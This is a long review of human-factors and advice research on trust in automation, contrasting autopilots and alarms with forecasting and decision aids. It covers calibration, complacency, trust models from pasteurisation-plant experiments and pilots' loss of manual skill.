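# Automation that relieves workload and systems that advise human judgement: how trust in the two differs

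## The two kinds of system and where the line between them falls

Research on trust in automation is about how far people depend on machines to do their work or advise them on it, and whether the machines deserve that trust. The research comes from two fields. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, began with cockpits, ships and control rooms, where a machine takes over a task or monitors one. Researchers on judgement and forecasting began with how people use a second opinion, and later studied second opinions produced by computers. Both groups write about "trust" and cite each other, but they have in mind machines that put people in rather different positions.

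When an airliner's crew selects a cruising altitude of 35,000 feet, the autopilot compares the measured altitude with the selected one and moves the control surfaces to keep the difference close to zero. This frees the pilots to handle radio calls, check the fuel and watch the weather ahead. Anyone can tell from the altimeter whether the autopilot is holding the altitude. If the aircraft sank to 34,000 feet when nobody wanted it to, two competent pilots would agree that something had gone wrong.

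Suppose a purchasing manager has to order next month's stock of kettles. A forecasting program fits a statistical model to past sales and predicts 1,200, but the manager had been thinking of 1,500. The manager can't check today which number is better. A month later the firm has sold 1,340, but even then the manager can't conclude much, because a sound forecasting method misses by some amount nearly every month.

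The autopilot is *low-level automation*, which carries out or monitors a well-specified function with a known correct output to relieve an operator of work. The forecasting program is a *judgmental system*, which gives an estimate, a diagnosis or a recommendation on an uncertain question to supplement or replace a person's judgement. The program supplements the manager's judgement if she settles on a figure between 1,200 and 1,500, and replaces it if the firm lets the program place the orders.

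### Trust, reliance and how they go wrong

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This excludes cases where the person can effortlessly verify every output before acting, or loses nothing if an output is wrong. Prahl (2018), in *Mortal Versus Machine*, a dissertation comparing human and automated advisors, therefore requires experiments to give participants a real choice about using the advice and something to lose if it is worse than their own estimate. A patient who has minutes to decide and follows the doctor's recommendation has had no such choice, so their obedience is poor evidence of trust.

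*Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on what a system does or outputs. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using an older model from social psychology, in which beliefs feed an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. For example, a pilot may trust the autopilot and still fly by hand because engaging it would take longer than the manoeuvre. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also raise or lower reliance without changing trust.

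Advice researchers mostly work without this separation. Their standard measure is the *weight on advice*, the share of the distance from one's first estimate to the advice that one moves after seeing it:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If the manager starts at 1,500, sees 1,200 and orders 1,400, she has moved 100 of a possible 300, a weight of one third. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the program, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted its figure. Daschner and Obermaier (2022), in *Algorithm aversion?*, call this quantity "behavioural trust". They measure "cognitive trust" separately, with a questionnaire about the advisor's competence, benevolence and integrity and the participant's willingness to depend on it. Their cognitive trust therefore consists of beliefs and intentions, which Lee and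 See place on either side of trust. Prahl concedes a tension between defining trust as a mental state and measuring it as a change in numbers, and prefers the plainer term "advice-utilization". So when a forecasting paper reports that people trusted an algorithm less, it often means that they moved less towards its figure, perhaps because they distrusted the algorithm or because they were sure of their own number.

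*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's capability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also define resolution as how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. An operator who trusts a system that is right 60 per cent of the time about as much as one that is right 95 per cent of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is whether a person trusts particular parts of a system separately, as when a pilot might trust the altitude hold but doubt the automatic landing.

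*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) names the resulting failures. *Misuse* is overreliance, which leads to lapses in monitoring or to biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse, commonly caused by false alarms. A third term, *abuse*, refers to designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on the people involved. Lee and See give two examples of misuse. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Their example of disuse is that some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

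Human factors researchers further divide misuse into *complacency*, which is checking automation less often than its reliability warrants, and *automation bias*, which is following a system's wrong output or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For alarms, they also distinguish *compliance*, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from relying on its silence. Researchers who study advice use *algorithm aversion* for preferring human judgement to an algorithm that performs as well or better, and *algorithm appreciation* for the opposite. They have also adopted the *perfect automation schema* from human factors research. This is the expectation that machines make almost no errors, which means an error reduces trust in a machine more than the same error reduces trust in a person.

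Judging misuse or disuse requires a standard, and the standard differs between the two opening cases. For the *Royal Majesty* it was the ship's true position, and a single day was enough to show that the crew had relied on the system wrongly. Suppose the purchasing manager adopts the program's figure of 1,200 kettles outright and customers then ask for 1,500. That error alone does not mean she misused the program. If its errors over two years are half the size of hers, adopting its figures was the right policy despite the bad month. Misuse of a judgmental system lies in a habit over many cases, so one case seldom reveals it.

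### Stages and levels

Human factors researchers had two schemes for classifying automated systems before forecasts became much of a concern. Neither scheme separates low-level automation from judgmental systems, though both come close.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed a framework for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent. It follows the steps of human information processing. A machine can help a person to acquire information, to analyse it, to choose an action or to carry the action out, and at each of these stages it can do more of the work or less. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, a NASA report on cockpit aids, illustrate the stages like this:

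| Stage | Less automation | More automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | General alert or alarm | Alert specific to one aircraft system |
| Analysing information | Display that brings readings together | Suggested diagnosis |
| Choosing an action | Several options to choose from | A single command, such as "climb, climb" |
| Carrying out the action | Acts after the human consents | Acts autonomously |

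The effect of a machine's errors depends partly on the stage at which it helps. Mosier and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots in a simulator flew the same aircraft into the same icing conditions, with only the type of display differing. One type showed where ice was building up, and the other told the pilot what to do about it. Both improved performance when they were correct. When they were wrong, performance suffered more among the pilots who received commands, presumably because a pilot who has worked through the problem is more likely to notice that the answer doesn't fit.

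The older scheme grew out of work on undersea vehicles, where an operator at the surface controls a submersible's arms and sensors from a distance and has to settle how much to leave to the computer. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, introduced a ten-level scale for this purpose. In Sheridan's later version, which Mosier and colleagues reprint, it runs roughly as follows:

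1. The human makes all decisions.
2. The computer offers all the alternatives.
3. The computer offers some alternatives.
4. The computer offers one alternative.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer carries it out unless the human vetoes it in time.
7. The computer acts, then informs the human.
8. The computer acts, and informs the human on request.
9. The computer acts, and its program determines whether to inform the human.
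10. The computer decides and acts autonomously.

Endsley and Kaber (1999) drew up a different set of ten levels, with finer steps at the bottom for whether the human, the machine or both generate the options. The levels in the two lists do not match by number, and Mosier and colleagues point out that Sheridan's level 3 resembles Endsley and Kaber's level 7. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, which involved tracking and dealing with moving targets, people performed best when they assessed the situation and thought up the possible responses themselves, and the automation only helped to carry them out. Many writers treat this result as a reason to keep levels of automation low. Mosier and colleagues are more cautious, because the levels in that study combined the automation of information with the automation of control and did not vary how much help people had in acquiring and analysing information.

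Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agree with him that models built on human information processing may not describe what operators of complex systems do, and that outcomes in working plants differ from the models' predictions. This is a serious objection to using stages and levels of automation to predict behaviour, but less so to using them to describe which tasks the person does and which the machine does.

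### Two meanings of "low-level"

Daschner and Obermaier write that research on the perfect automation schema deals mainly with "low levels of automation (e.g. a detection aid)". By this they mean systems for tasks that can be determined well in advance, so that an error is visible when someone decides whether to trust the system. Prahl uses a similar phrase, "lower levels of automation", to describe the machine's authority rather than its task, meaning systems that only advise while a human remains responsible for the decision.

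The two senses are easy to mix up because some systems are low in both. A detection aid that marks a suspicious shape on a scanner image has a simple task, since the shape either is a weapon or isn't, and it leaves the decision to a person. Most other systems rank differently in the two senses, and the two opening examples are each high in one and low in the other. The autopilot has a simple, well-specified task, but it adjusts the controls continually without needing approval, which puts it at level 7 or above on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The forecasting program has an uncertain task but no authority. It offers one number for a person to consider, which puts it at level 4.

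Prahl's example makes it clearer that the two senses are independent. An automated sales forecasting system may supply an estimate for somebody to consider. At a higher level of automation, it may make the decision but let a human override it, and at the highest level it operates with no human involvement. Raising the level changes who acts on the forecast and who feels responsible for it, but the statistical model could be the same at every level, and the forecast would be just as uncertain.

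The rest of this report uses "low-level automation" in Daschner and Obermaier's sense. An autopilot therefore counts as low-level automation despite ranking high on the ten-level scale, while a demand forecast ranks low on that scale but does not count.

### Three tests

Daschner and Obermaier, who had people forecast product demand with advice from an algorithm or a colleague, explain the distinction most fully. They argue that automation has mostly served standardised tasks, in which a person can tell whether the output is right or wrong at the time of the decision. Even without formal feedback, the person can form a fair impression of the machine and adjust their trust when they see bad output. Forecasts are inherently uncertain and almost impossible to get perfectly right. Their errors are less visible, and the true value is known only later. When a forecast misses, the person struggles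 to tell whether the algorithm is fundamentally flawed or the error was random and no method could have avoided it.

It helps to separate the ideas in that passage into three tests that can be applied to any system. The third test comes less from the passage than from how advice researchers set up their experiments.

A specification fixes the autopilot's correct output in advance, as the selected altitude, but nothing does this for the demand forecast. Prahl uses a related idea from research on group decisions, task demonstrability, which runs from tasks with a clear correct answer, like 2+2, to tasks with none, like judging whether a musical performance is good. Demand forecasting lies somewhere between, since the answer does not exist yet but will. Recommendations are further than forecasts from having a clear correct answer. Two surgeons may agree that a tumour has a 30 per cent chance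 of being malignant and still disagree about operating, because they weigh the harm of needless surgery differently, and no later fact will prove either of them wrong.

Neither the difficulty of the task nor the sophistication of the machine determines which kind a system is. Holding an airliner level in turbulence is a hard control problem, but a dial can show whether the plane is level. A system that advises human judgement may produce its forecast just by averaging the last three months.

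The two kinds of system differ in how soon an error shows. An altitude error shows in seconds, while a forecasting error takes weeks. Some errors never show. If a manager orders 1,200 kettles and sells them all, the records show sales of 1,200 but don't count the customers who found an empty shelf, so a forecast that was too low can look perfect.

The test is whether an error could be detected at the time, even if nobody detects it. The *Royal Majesty* is therefore not a counterexample, although the error was in a well-specified function and went unnoticed for a day. Somebody could in principle have established the ship's true position at any point in those 24 hours, but the checking failed. By contrast, no check on the first of the month can show whether 1,200 is right.

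**Does the person hold a rival judgement?** The purchasing manager had 1,500 in mind before the program produced anything. A pilot has no rival opinion about what altitude the aircraft should hold, because the pilot selected it. The pilot may well have a view on who would fly better, but that view compares skill at a task, whereas the manager disagrees with the program about the answer. Weight on advice, the main measure in advice research, cannot be computed without a rival judgement, because the person's first estimate appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

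The tests agree in clear cases. The table applies them to eight systems in typical use. It also gives each system's approximate level on the ten-level scale, to show that the level has little to do with the result.

| System | Does a specification fix the correct output? | When does an error show? | Does the person hold a rival judgement? | Level | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot holding an altitude | Yes | Seconds | No | 7 or above | Low-level automation |
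| Reactor alarm on a pressure limit | Yes | Minutes, against other instruments | Seldom | 1 | Low-level automation |
| Collision-avoidance advisory | Largely: keep the aircraft apart | Seconds | Sometimes, but procedure sets it aside | 4 | Low-level automation in the form of advice |
| Reactor fault-diagnosis aid | For faults the designers foresaw | Minutes to hours | Often | 4 | Either, depending on the fault |
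| Demand forecast | No | Weeks | Yes | 4 | Judgmental system |
| Automatic ordering from a forecast | No | Weeks | Only if somebody still forecasts | 6 to 10 | Judgmental system that supersedes |
| Sepsis alert | For the rule, not for the illness | Hours, days or never | Yes | 1 to 4 | Judgmental system in the form of an alarm |
| Chatbot asked for a diagnosis | No | Days or never | A doctor does; a patient may not | 3 or 4 | Judgmental system |

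The collision-avoidance advisory, the "climb, climb" of the NASA report, is closer to an autopilot than to advice, although it gives a person a recommendation, as the kettle forecast does. Equipment on board tracks a nearby aircraft, computes a manoeuvre that will keep the two apart, and announces it for the pilot to carry out. The goal is a definite separation between the two aircraft, and the outcome comes within a minute. A pilot may have a different view, from looking out of the window or from a controller's instruction, but airlines train crews to follow the advisory at once, so they don't weigh it against their own judgement as they would with advice.

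A fault-diagnosis aid in a reactor control room identifies the likely cause of a set of abnormal readings. When one valve has stuck and the designers provided for stuck valves, the aid is close to low-level automation. When faults combine, it can become a system that advises human judgement, even in the middle of a shift. Mosier and colleagues describe a similar change in aviation. In November 2010 an engine of a Qantas Airbus A380 broke apart shortly after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged many other systems. For more than 90 minutes the crew worked through alerts from the aircraft's central monitoring system. Each alert concerned a specific equipment state, such as low hydraulic fluid, a failed electrical bus or inoperative slats, but together they directed the crew to repeat the same actions while a fuel leak put the aircraft further out of balance. The crew eventually set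 the list aside, worked out which systems were still usable, and landed safely on that basis. The monitoring logic could check for faults with specified answers, such as low hydraulic fluid, but it had no means of evaluating the wider situation, and there was no specified answer for what to do with this particular aircraft.

A sepsis alert is software in a hospital's records system that flags patients whose readings suggest sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Like the reactor alarm, it interrupts someone when a reading crosses a threshold. But it can be correct about the readings and wrong about the illness. Anyone can check whether the patient's temperature and pulse exceed the limits in the rule. The doctor cares about whether the patient has sepsis, and she has her own opinion on that from the bedside. Acting on the alert can also make it harder to tell whether it was right.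 If she gives antibiotics and the patient recovers, the alert may have caught the sepsis in time, or the patient may never have had sepsis.

A chatbot falls on both sides of the line. It performs a specified function when it converts a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and the user can quickly check the result. If the user asks what is causing a rash, it gives an opinion on an uncertain question, in the same window and the same confident prose. The user matters too, because a dermatologist can compare the reply with her own judgement, while a worried parent may have only the reply. The line therefore depends on both the function and the person using it, so classifying systems by product name will often be wrong.

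### One theory of trust or two

Researchers can accept all this and still disagree about whether the two kinds of system need different theories of trust.

The view that one theory can cover both kinds of system fits most naturally with Lee and See's work. Their definition of automation includes technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, so it covers both the autopilot and the forecast. Their definition of trust covers human agents too. They hold that trust guides reliance most when a system is too complex to understand fully and the situation calls for behaviour that procedures cannot prescribe. On that account, trust ordinarily involves uncertainty, and a forecast just involves more of it. In their model, trust rests on information about a system's performance, process and purpose, or roughly how well it does, how it works and what it is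 for. The three tests then describe how much of this information a person can get. On this view, trust works the same way for the pilot and the manager, and only their information differs. The pilot constantly gets evidence of performance, while the manager gets little and must rely on what she knows about the method and the people who chose it.

Daschner and Obermaier take the other view, at least on the part of the theory that deals with errors. In automation studies, people seem to stop regarding a machine as near-perfect when its accuracy falls below about 70 per cent. Daschner and Obermaier deny, for instance, that this threshold can carry over to forecasting, and the arithmetic supports them. An alarm is right or wrong each time, so a percentage of correct outputs makes sense for it. A demand forecast is almost never exactly right, so they measure accuracy as the percentage by which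 it misses. On that scale, 70 per cent correct has no equivalent until someone decides how close a forecast must be to count as correct.

The human's role also differs. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the jobs that automation was creating as ones with very high responsibility and very little to do. People who monitor an autopilot have this kind of job, and their typical failure is a lapse of attention. The purchasing manager is already paying attention to the forecast, so her likely error is to give it too much or too little weight. A theory that explains why attention lapses during hours of faultless operation does not obviously explain why someone moves an estimate a third of the way towards a forecast.

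The two views differ on whether the tests change only the evidence people have, or also what they do with it. One way to find out would be to see whether a forecaster's trust starts to behave like a pilot's when she can learn at once whether each miss came from a flaw in the program or from ordinary bad luck. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) comes close to testing this by applying the methods of automation research to a judgmental system. Participants decided whether a school should close because of expected snow, with the help of an automated snowfall prediction that was either 70 or 90 per cent reliable. In one experiment, with 208 participants, the errors came from the difficulty of predicting a noisy environment, and in the other, with 163, they came from miscalculation by the algorithm. The study therefore uses a single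 framework, as Lee and See would recommend, to vary the source of error, which Daschner and Obermaier say forecasters cannot make out. However, the type of error differs between the experiments rather than within one of them, so any contrast may partly reflect differences between the two samples.

The definitions favour a single theory. Every part of "an attitude towards an agent under uncertainty and vulnerability" that fits an autopilot also fits a forecast, and a separate concept of trust for each would make overlapping cases, such as the sepsis alert, impossible to discuss. The case for two theories is strongest on calibration. A pilot can compare the autopilot's performance with the altitude it should be holding, but the manager has no such standard on the day she orders. She can only compare the program's forecast with another fallible forecast, usually her own.

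## Autopilots and process control: how operators come to trust a machine that acts

A pilot who selects 35,000 feet and sees the altimeter settle there has some evidence that the autopilot works, and can check it again a few seconds later. Trust in low-level automation builds up from many such comparisons. The machine acts, the operator compares the result with what they asked for, their trust rises or falls, and they either leave the machine running or take over. Their choice affects what they learn next, because a pilot who flies by hand gets little evidence of how well the autopilot would have done.

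Researchers learned much of what they know about this loop from simulated pasteurisation plants rather than aircraft. A simulation lets them break a pump on purpose, ask the operator about trust after every run, and record whether the operator or the automation was controlling the pump. The drawback is that a simulated failure puts no one in danger.

### The pasteurisation plant

In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, Muir and Moray (1996) asked operators to run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Jieun Lee (2020) later rebuilt the simulation to repeat the experiment in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Raw milk flows from a main vat through a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at 70 to 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurised, hotter milk goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the main vat. The operator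 must set the heater by hand, but can either type in a flow rate for the pump or switch on an automatic controller that matches the pump to the incoming milk.

The experiment then made the pump worse in controlled ways. In the rebuilt version, it delivered exactly the flow requested, 10 per cent too much every time, or an amount that varied at random around the request. Its display was accurate, 10 per cent too high, or randomly wrong. Each operator ran all nine plants that combined one kind of pump with one kind of display, and rated their trust in the pump after every run.

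Muir and Moray found that trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's output. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to other automatic components. Operators used the automation they trusted and monitored it less, and they did the job by hand when they distrusted it.

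Some other results have held up less well. Muir had adapted a theory of trust between people in close relationships, in which trust rests first on *predictability* (the partner behaves consistently), then on *dependability* (the partner can be counted on), and finally on *faith* that the partner will cope with whatever happens in future. Muir and Moray found the reverse order for the pump. Faith was the best predictor of overall trust at first, and predictability became the best only at the end. That could make sense, since a new operator has seen too little of the pump to rely on anything but faith. However, dependability was the best predictor throughout Jieun Lee's first repetition, and at every point except the end of training in the second. FORRT's entry on *Trust in automation. Part II*, in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to replicate the study, which it records as failed.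 The original had six operators and Lee's repetitions analysed nine and ten, so none of the three studies is strong evidence for a particular order.

The studies also differ in how much operators used the automation. The original operators left the pump on automatic for about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 64 and 27 per cent in the repetitions. Jieun Lee suggests that people have become used to automation since the 1980s. That may explain part of the difference, but the two repetitions differ more from each other than the second does from the original. Operators within the same study also varied. In the first repetition, three of the nine always ran the pump by hand and another three always left it on automatic.

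In the rebuilt plant, trust and performance also responded to different faults, which is awkward for calibration. Operators successfully pasteurised 91 per cent of the milk with a pump that always delivered 10 per cent too much, compared with 95 per cent with a pump that varied at random. Their overall trust did not differ reliably between the pumps, but it did differ between the displays, averaging 83 out of 100 when the display was accurate and 75 when it was randomly wrong. Operators seem to have judged the pump by its gauge, and an erratic gauge bothered them more than a steady error in the flow. Pilots also watch results through instruments, so a faulty instrument could make them distrust a good autopilot.

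### How trust changes from one trial to the next

Lee and Moray (1992) used a similar plant, which pasteurised orange juice, to measure how trust changes over time. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, recount that each participant completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 at the end of each. Lee and Moray fitted an equation to these ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, who wanted to adapt it for military cockpits, give it with its coefficients:

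$$T_t = 0.570\,T_{t-1} - 0.740\,F_t + (0.740)(0.400)\,F_{t-1} + 0.062\,P_t - (0.062)(0.210)\,P_{t-1}$$

Here $T$ is trust, $F$ is the size of the fault, and $P$ is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible. The subscripts mark the current trial and the one before. Lee and Moray coded faults from 1 to 4, for equipment that was off by an average of 15, 20, 30 or 35 per cent. Adding earlier trials to the equation did not improve the fit.

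Suppose an operator's trust is steady at 8 when a size-4 fault occurs for a single trial and lowers the plant's performance by 20 points. The fault reduces trust by 0.740 × 4, or 2.96 points, and the lost performance reduces it by another 0.062 × 20, or 1.24, so trust drops to 3.8. On the next trial the equipment works again and performance returns to normal. The operator carries over 57 per cent of the drop, but the terms for the previous trial cancel more than half of that, and trust rises to about 7.05. Over the following two trials it reaches 7.46 and then 7.69. A repaired machine therefore regains most of the lost trust at once and the rest gradually. The effect of poor performance also lasts longer than that of the fault itself, with 36 per cent of the performance effect remaining after one trial, compared with 17 per cent of the fault effect.

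Jieun Lee reports that trust in this experiment was lowest when a persistent fault first appeared and then recovered somewhat, even though the fault continued. The equation can reproduce this if performance improves, as it would if the operators learned to work around the fault. If a pump always delivers 10 per cent too much, for example, they could set it to deliver less.

Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the model does not explain why trust should be a linear combination of these quantities, and that it needs measurements of faults and performance that may not be available in other settings. The equation also allows trust to exceed the scale's maximum of 10. With no faults and perfect performance, trust settles at about 11.4. The equation is therefore safer to use for changes in trust than for the level of trust.

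### When operators take back control

An operator might trust the automatic controller a good deal and still think they can do better themselves. John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, the dissertation behind much of Lee and Moray's work, asked operators to rate both their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. The choice followed the difference between the two:

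$$\text{preference for automatic control} = \text{trust} - \text{self-confidence}$$

Operators tend to leave the machine in charge when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and tend to take over when their self-confidence is greater. The full model also includes changes in trust and self-confidence over time and a bias for each individual, since some people lean towards manual control whatever their ratings. It accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers, and it also described operators' choices in a further experiment with different faults.

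Suppose the operator whose trust fell from 8 to 3.8 has a self-confidence of 5. Before the fault, the difference between her trust and her self-confidence was +3, so she used the automatic controller. During the fault it is −1.2, and she takes over. One trial later her trust is back to 7.05, the difference is +2.05, and she hands control back. If she is biased towards manual control and uses the machine only when trust exceeds self-confidence by 2.5 points, she still starts on automatic, but after the fault she stays on manual until the third trial after the repair, when the difference reaches +2.69. If her self-confidence also rises to 6 while she is practising, she won't go back to automatic even when her trust has fully recovered to 8, because the difference is then only 2.

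Such an operator is right to take over if she really has become better than the controller. The rule describes how people choose, and their choice is only as good as their ratings of the automation and of themselves. Someone whose trust in the automation is well calibrated can still misuse it because they underestimate themselves, or disuse it because they overestimate themselves.

The rule fits impressively well, but operators gave their ratings in the same sessions where they chose how to run the plant, and people may adjust what they say about a machine to match what they have just done with it. The evidence from the rebuilt plant is also weaker. In Jieun Lee's second repetition, operators used the automatic pump 31 per cent of the time when their trust exceeded their self-confidence and 25 per cent of the time when their self-confidence was higher. The difference is in the predicted direction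 but small. In the eight cases where the ratings were equal, operators used the pump least, at 18 per cent, which the rule does not predict.

People also hesitate before switching between automatic and manual control. Gao and Lee (2006), whose model Rodriguez and colleagues review, treat the current preference for automation as a weighted average of the previous preference and the present reasons for it, so a single bad trial may not be enough to make someone take over. Victor Riley, another researcher on automation use, suggested to Raeth and Reising that the delay may differ between switching automation off and switching it on. If the pilot could do the job by hand and the automation mainly saves work, a failure matters more to the pilot than a recovery, so the pilot will switch the automation off quickly when it fails and be slower to switch it on again.

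Applying the pasteuriser findings to aircraft takes further assumptions. Raeth and Reising let the simulated pilot remember more than one previous trial, extended the range of faults up to total failure, and added danger, because Riley had found that people rely less on automation that has proved unreliable when errors could have severe consequences. They then simulated a three-hour attack mission in which a decision aid fails twice. The model predicted that an inexperienced pilot's trust would fall to 42 per cent of its maximum and an experienced pilot's to 45 per cent. No pilots took part in the simulation, so the small gap reflects Raeth and Reising's assumptions about memory and danger. Renata and Lee, who model how trust in automation develops within teams, also note that studies of trust typically last only hours or days. But an airline pilot may use the same autopilot for years and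 rarely, if ever, see it fail.

### Complacency

In the cases so far, the operator always noticed the fault, but people check machines less when they trust them. Muir and Moray found this, and in the last of John Lee's experiments operators looked more often at automation they did not trust. Checking less is sensible up to a point, since an autopilot that needed constant watching would be of little use. It becomes a problem when operators check so rarely that they miss failures that should lower their trust.

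Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"*, tested how well people monitor automation, using a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched a set of engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability was constant, at either 87.5 or 56.25 per cent. For others, it switched between these levels every ten minutes. Participants with constant reliability caught roughly a third of the missed malfunctions, whereas those with variable reliability caught roughly four fifths. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and they caught nearly all the missed malfunctions whether or not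 the reliability varied.

Complacency in this experiment appeared when people had other work to do and gave it the attention they needed for checking the machine, so boredom alone does not explain it. The automation's consistency also mattered. When it performed the same way throughout, people apparently settled into a routine, even if it missed nearly half of all malfunctions, whereas those whose automation kept changing had a reason to keep checking it.

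Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and complacency*, object that missing a failure does not show that an operator was complacent. An operator with several tasks can't look at everything at once. If a gauge shows each malfunction for ten seconds, and the best way to divide their attention is to check it every 20 seconds, they will miss half of the malfunctions even if they check it on schedule. To establish complacency, a researcher must work out how often the operator should look and show that they looked less often. Parasuraman and colleagues had counted detections but had no such standard.

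The objection that participants had other tasks to do is a good one, and the comparison between groups only partly answers it. Participants with variable automation had the same other tasks and still caught far more malfunctions, so the workload did not make catching them impossible. But this does not show that the other participants checked too little. Checking the gauges more often leaves less attention for steering and fuel, and somebody has to decide how much a missed malfunction matters compared with mistakes in those tasks.

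Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, accept that judging complacency requires a standard for how much checking is enough, and they point to experiments that supply one. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), for instance, gave participants an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. The researchers knew which readings were needed to verify each diagnosis, so they could count how many of those each participant looked at. Participants typically checked less than verification required. Those who had seen the aid make mistakes during training checked more than those who had only been told that it could.

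Counting the necessary readings is clearly better than counting missed failures, but it does not settle whether operators should verify every diagnosis. If the aid is almost always right and checking takes a minute that the operator needs elsewhere, it may be better to skip some checks. The experiments show that people check less after the aid has performed well for a while. They are less conclusive about whether people check less than they should, which is part of the definition of complacency.

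### The work left to the operator

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned against artificially raising the computer's failure rate, even if varying reliability keeps people alert, because the operator will then not trust it. The paper's main concern is that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The rest is mostly monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails, and automation tends to weaken the abilities that both tasks require.

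An experienced operator who takes over a chemical process can change its output with a few well-timed adjustments, and the process moves smoothly to the new level. An inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly, so the output swings around the target. This skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching the automation may control the process no better than a beginner. Worse, such an operator will find it hard to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own adjustments. These problems arise when something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusually good handling.

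An operator who takes over from an automatic controller also needs to know what the plant is doing. Bainbridge observes that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no such chance and must act on very little information. Automation can also hide the early signs of trouble. A controller that compensates for a growing fault holds the readings steady until it no longer can, so the operator learns of the fault only once it is out of control.

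Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's work on vigilance, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down the readings does not help much, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. When a computer makes decisions because it can weigh more factors faster than a person can, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

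Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation*, later pooled 18 experiments on what happens as a system does more of the work. The results fit Bainbridge's argument rather well. While the automation worked, more of it improved performance and reduced workload. But people also had lower *situation awareness*, or knowledge of what was going on and what was likely to happen next, and they performed worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely to appear once a system not only analysed information but also chose actions, which also fits the pilots' results in the icing experiment.

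A designer who follows this pattern gives up some everyday performance for a better response to rare failures. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how rare the failures are and how much harm they do. The pattern may also be weaker outside the laboratory, as Jamieson and Skraaning's objection suggests, because an experiment with students and a simplified task can't reproduce an experienced crew's knowledge of its plant.

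### Pilots' manual skills

Airline pilots are a good test of Bainbridge's prediction because many learned to fly by hand and now spend most of each flight supervising an autopilot. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft mostly well, even though many said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

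*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) found more decay in manual flying skill. The study compared 126 airline pilots flying an approach by hand in a simulator, without the usual automatic guidance. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew it less precisely than short-haul pilots. The two studies are compatible if skills can become noticeably rougher without practice and still be good enough to keep an aircraft safe. Both suggest that recent practice matters and that years of experience do not fully make up for the lack of it. Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, giving them regular practice in a simulator. This is most important where the automation hardly ever fails, because those operators get the least practice in their ordinary work.

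The debate over how much a crew can leave to automation now includes how many pilots should be at the controls. In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published research on letting one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other rests. The research concluded that there was not enough evidence that this is as safe as having two pilots flying. The concerns included fatigue, a pilot falling ill unnoticed, and the loss of cross-checking between pilots. The autopilot does nearly all of the flying during the cruise, so the second pilot is there largely to notice what the first has missed.

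## Reactor monitoring and alarms: trusting a signal and trusting silence

In a reactor control room, a monitoring system does much of the checking that a second pilot does in a cockpit. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures, water levels and flows, and the system compares each reading with a limit set by engineers. If a reading crosses its limit, an alarm sounds or a light comes on. The system only alerts the operator, who has to work out what the alarm means and decide what to do.

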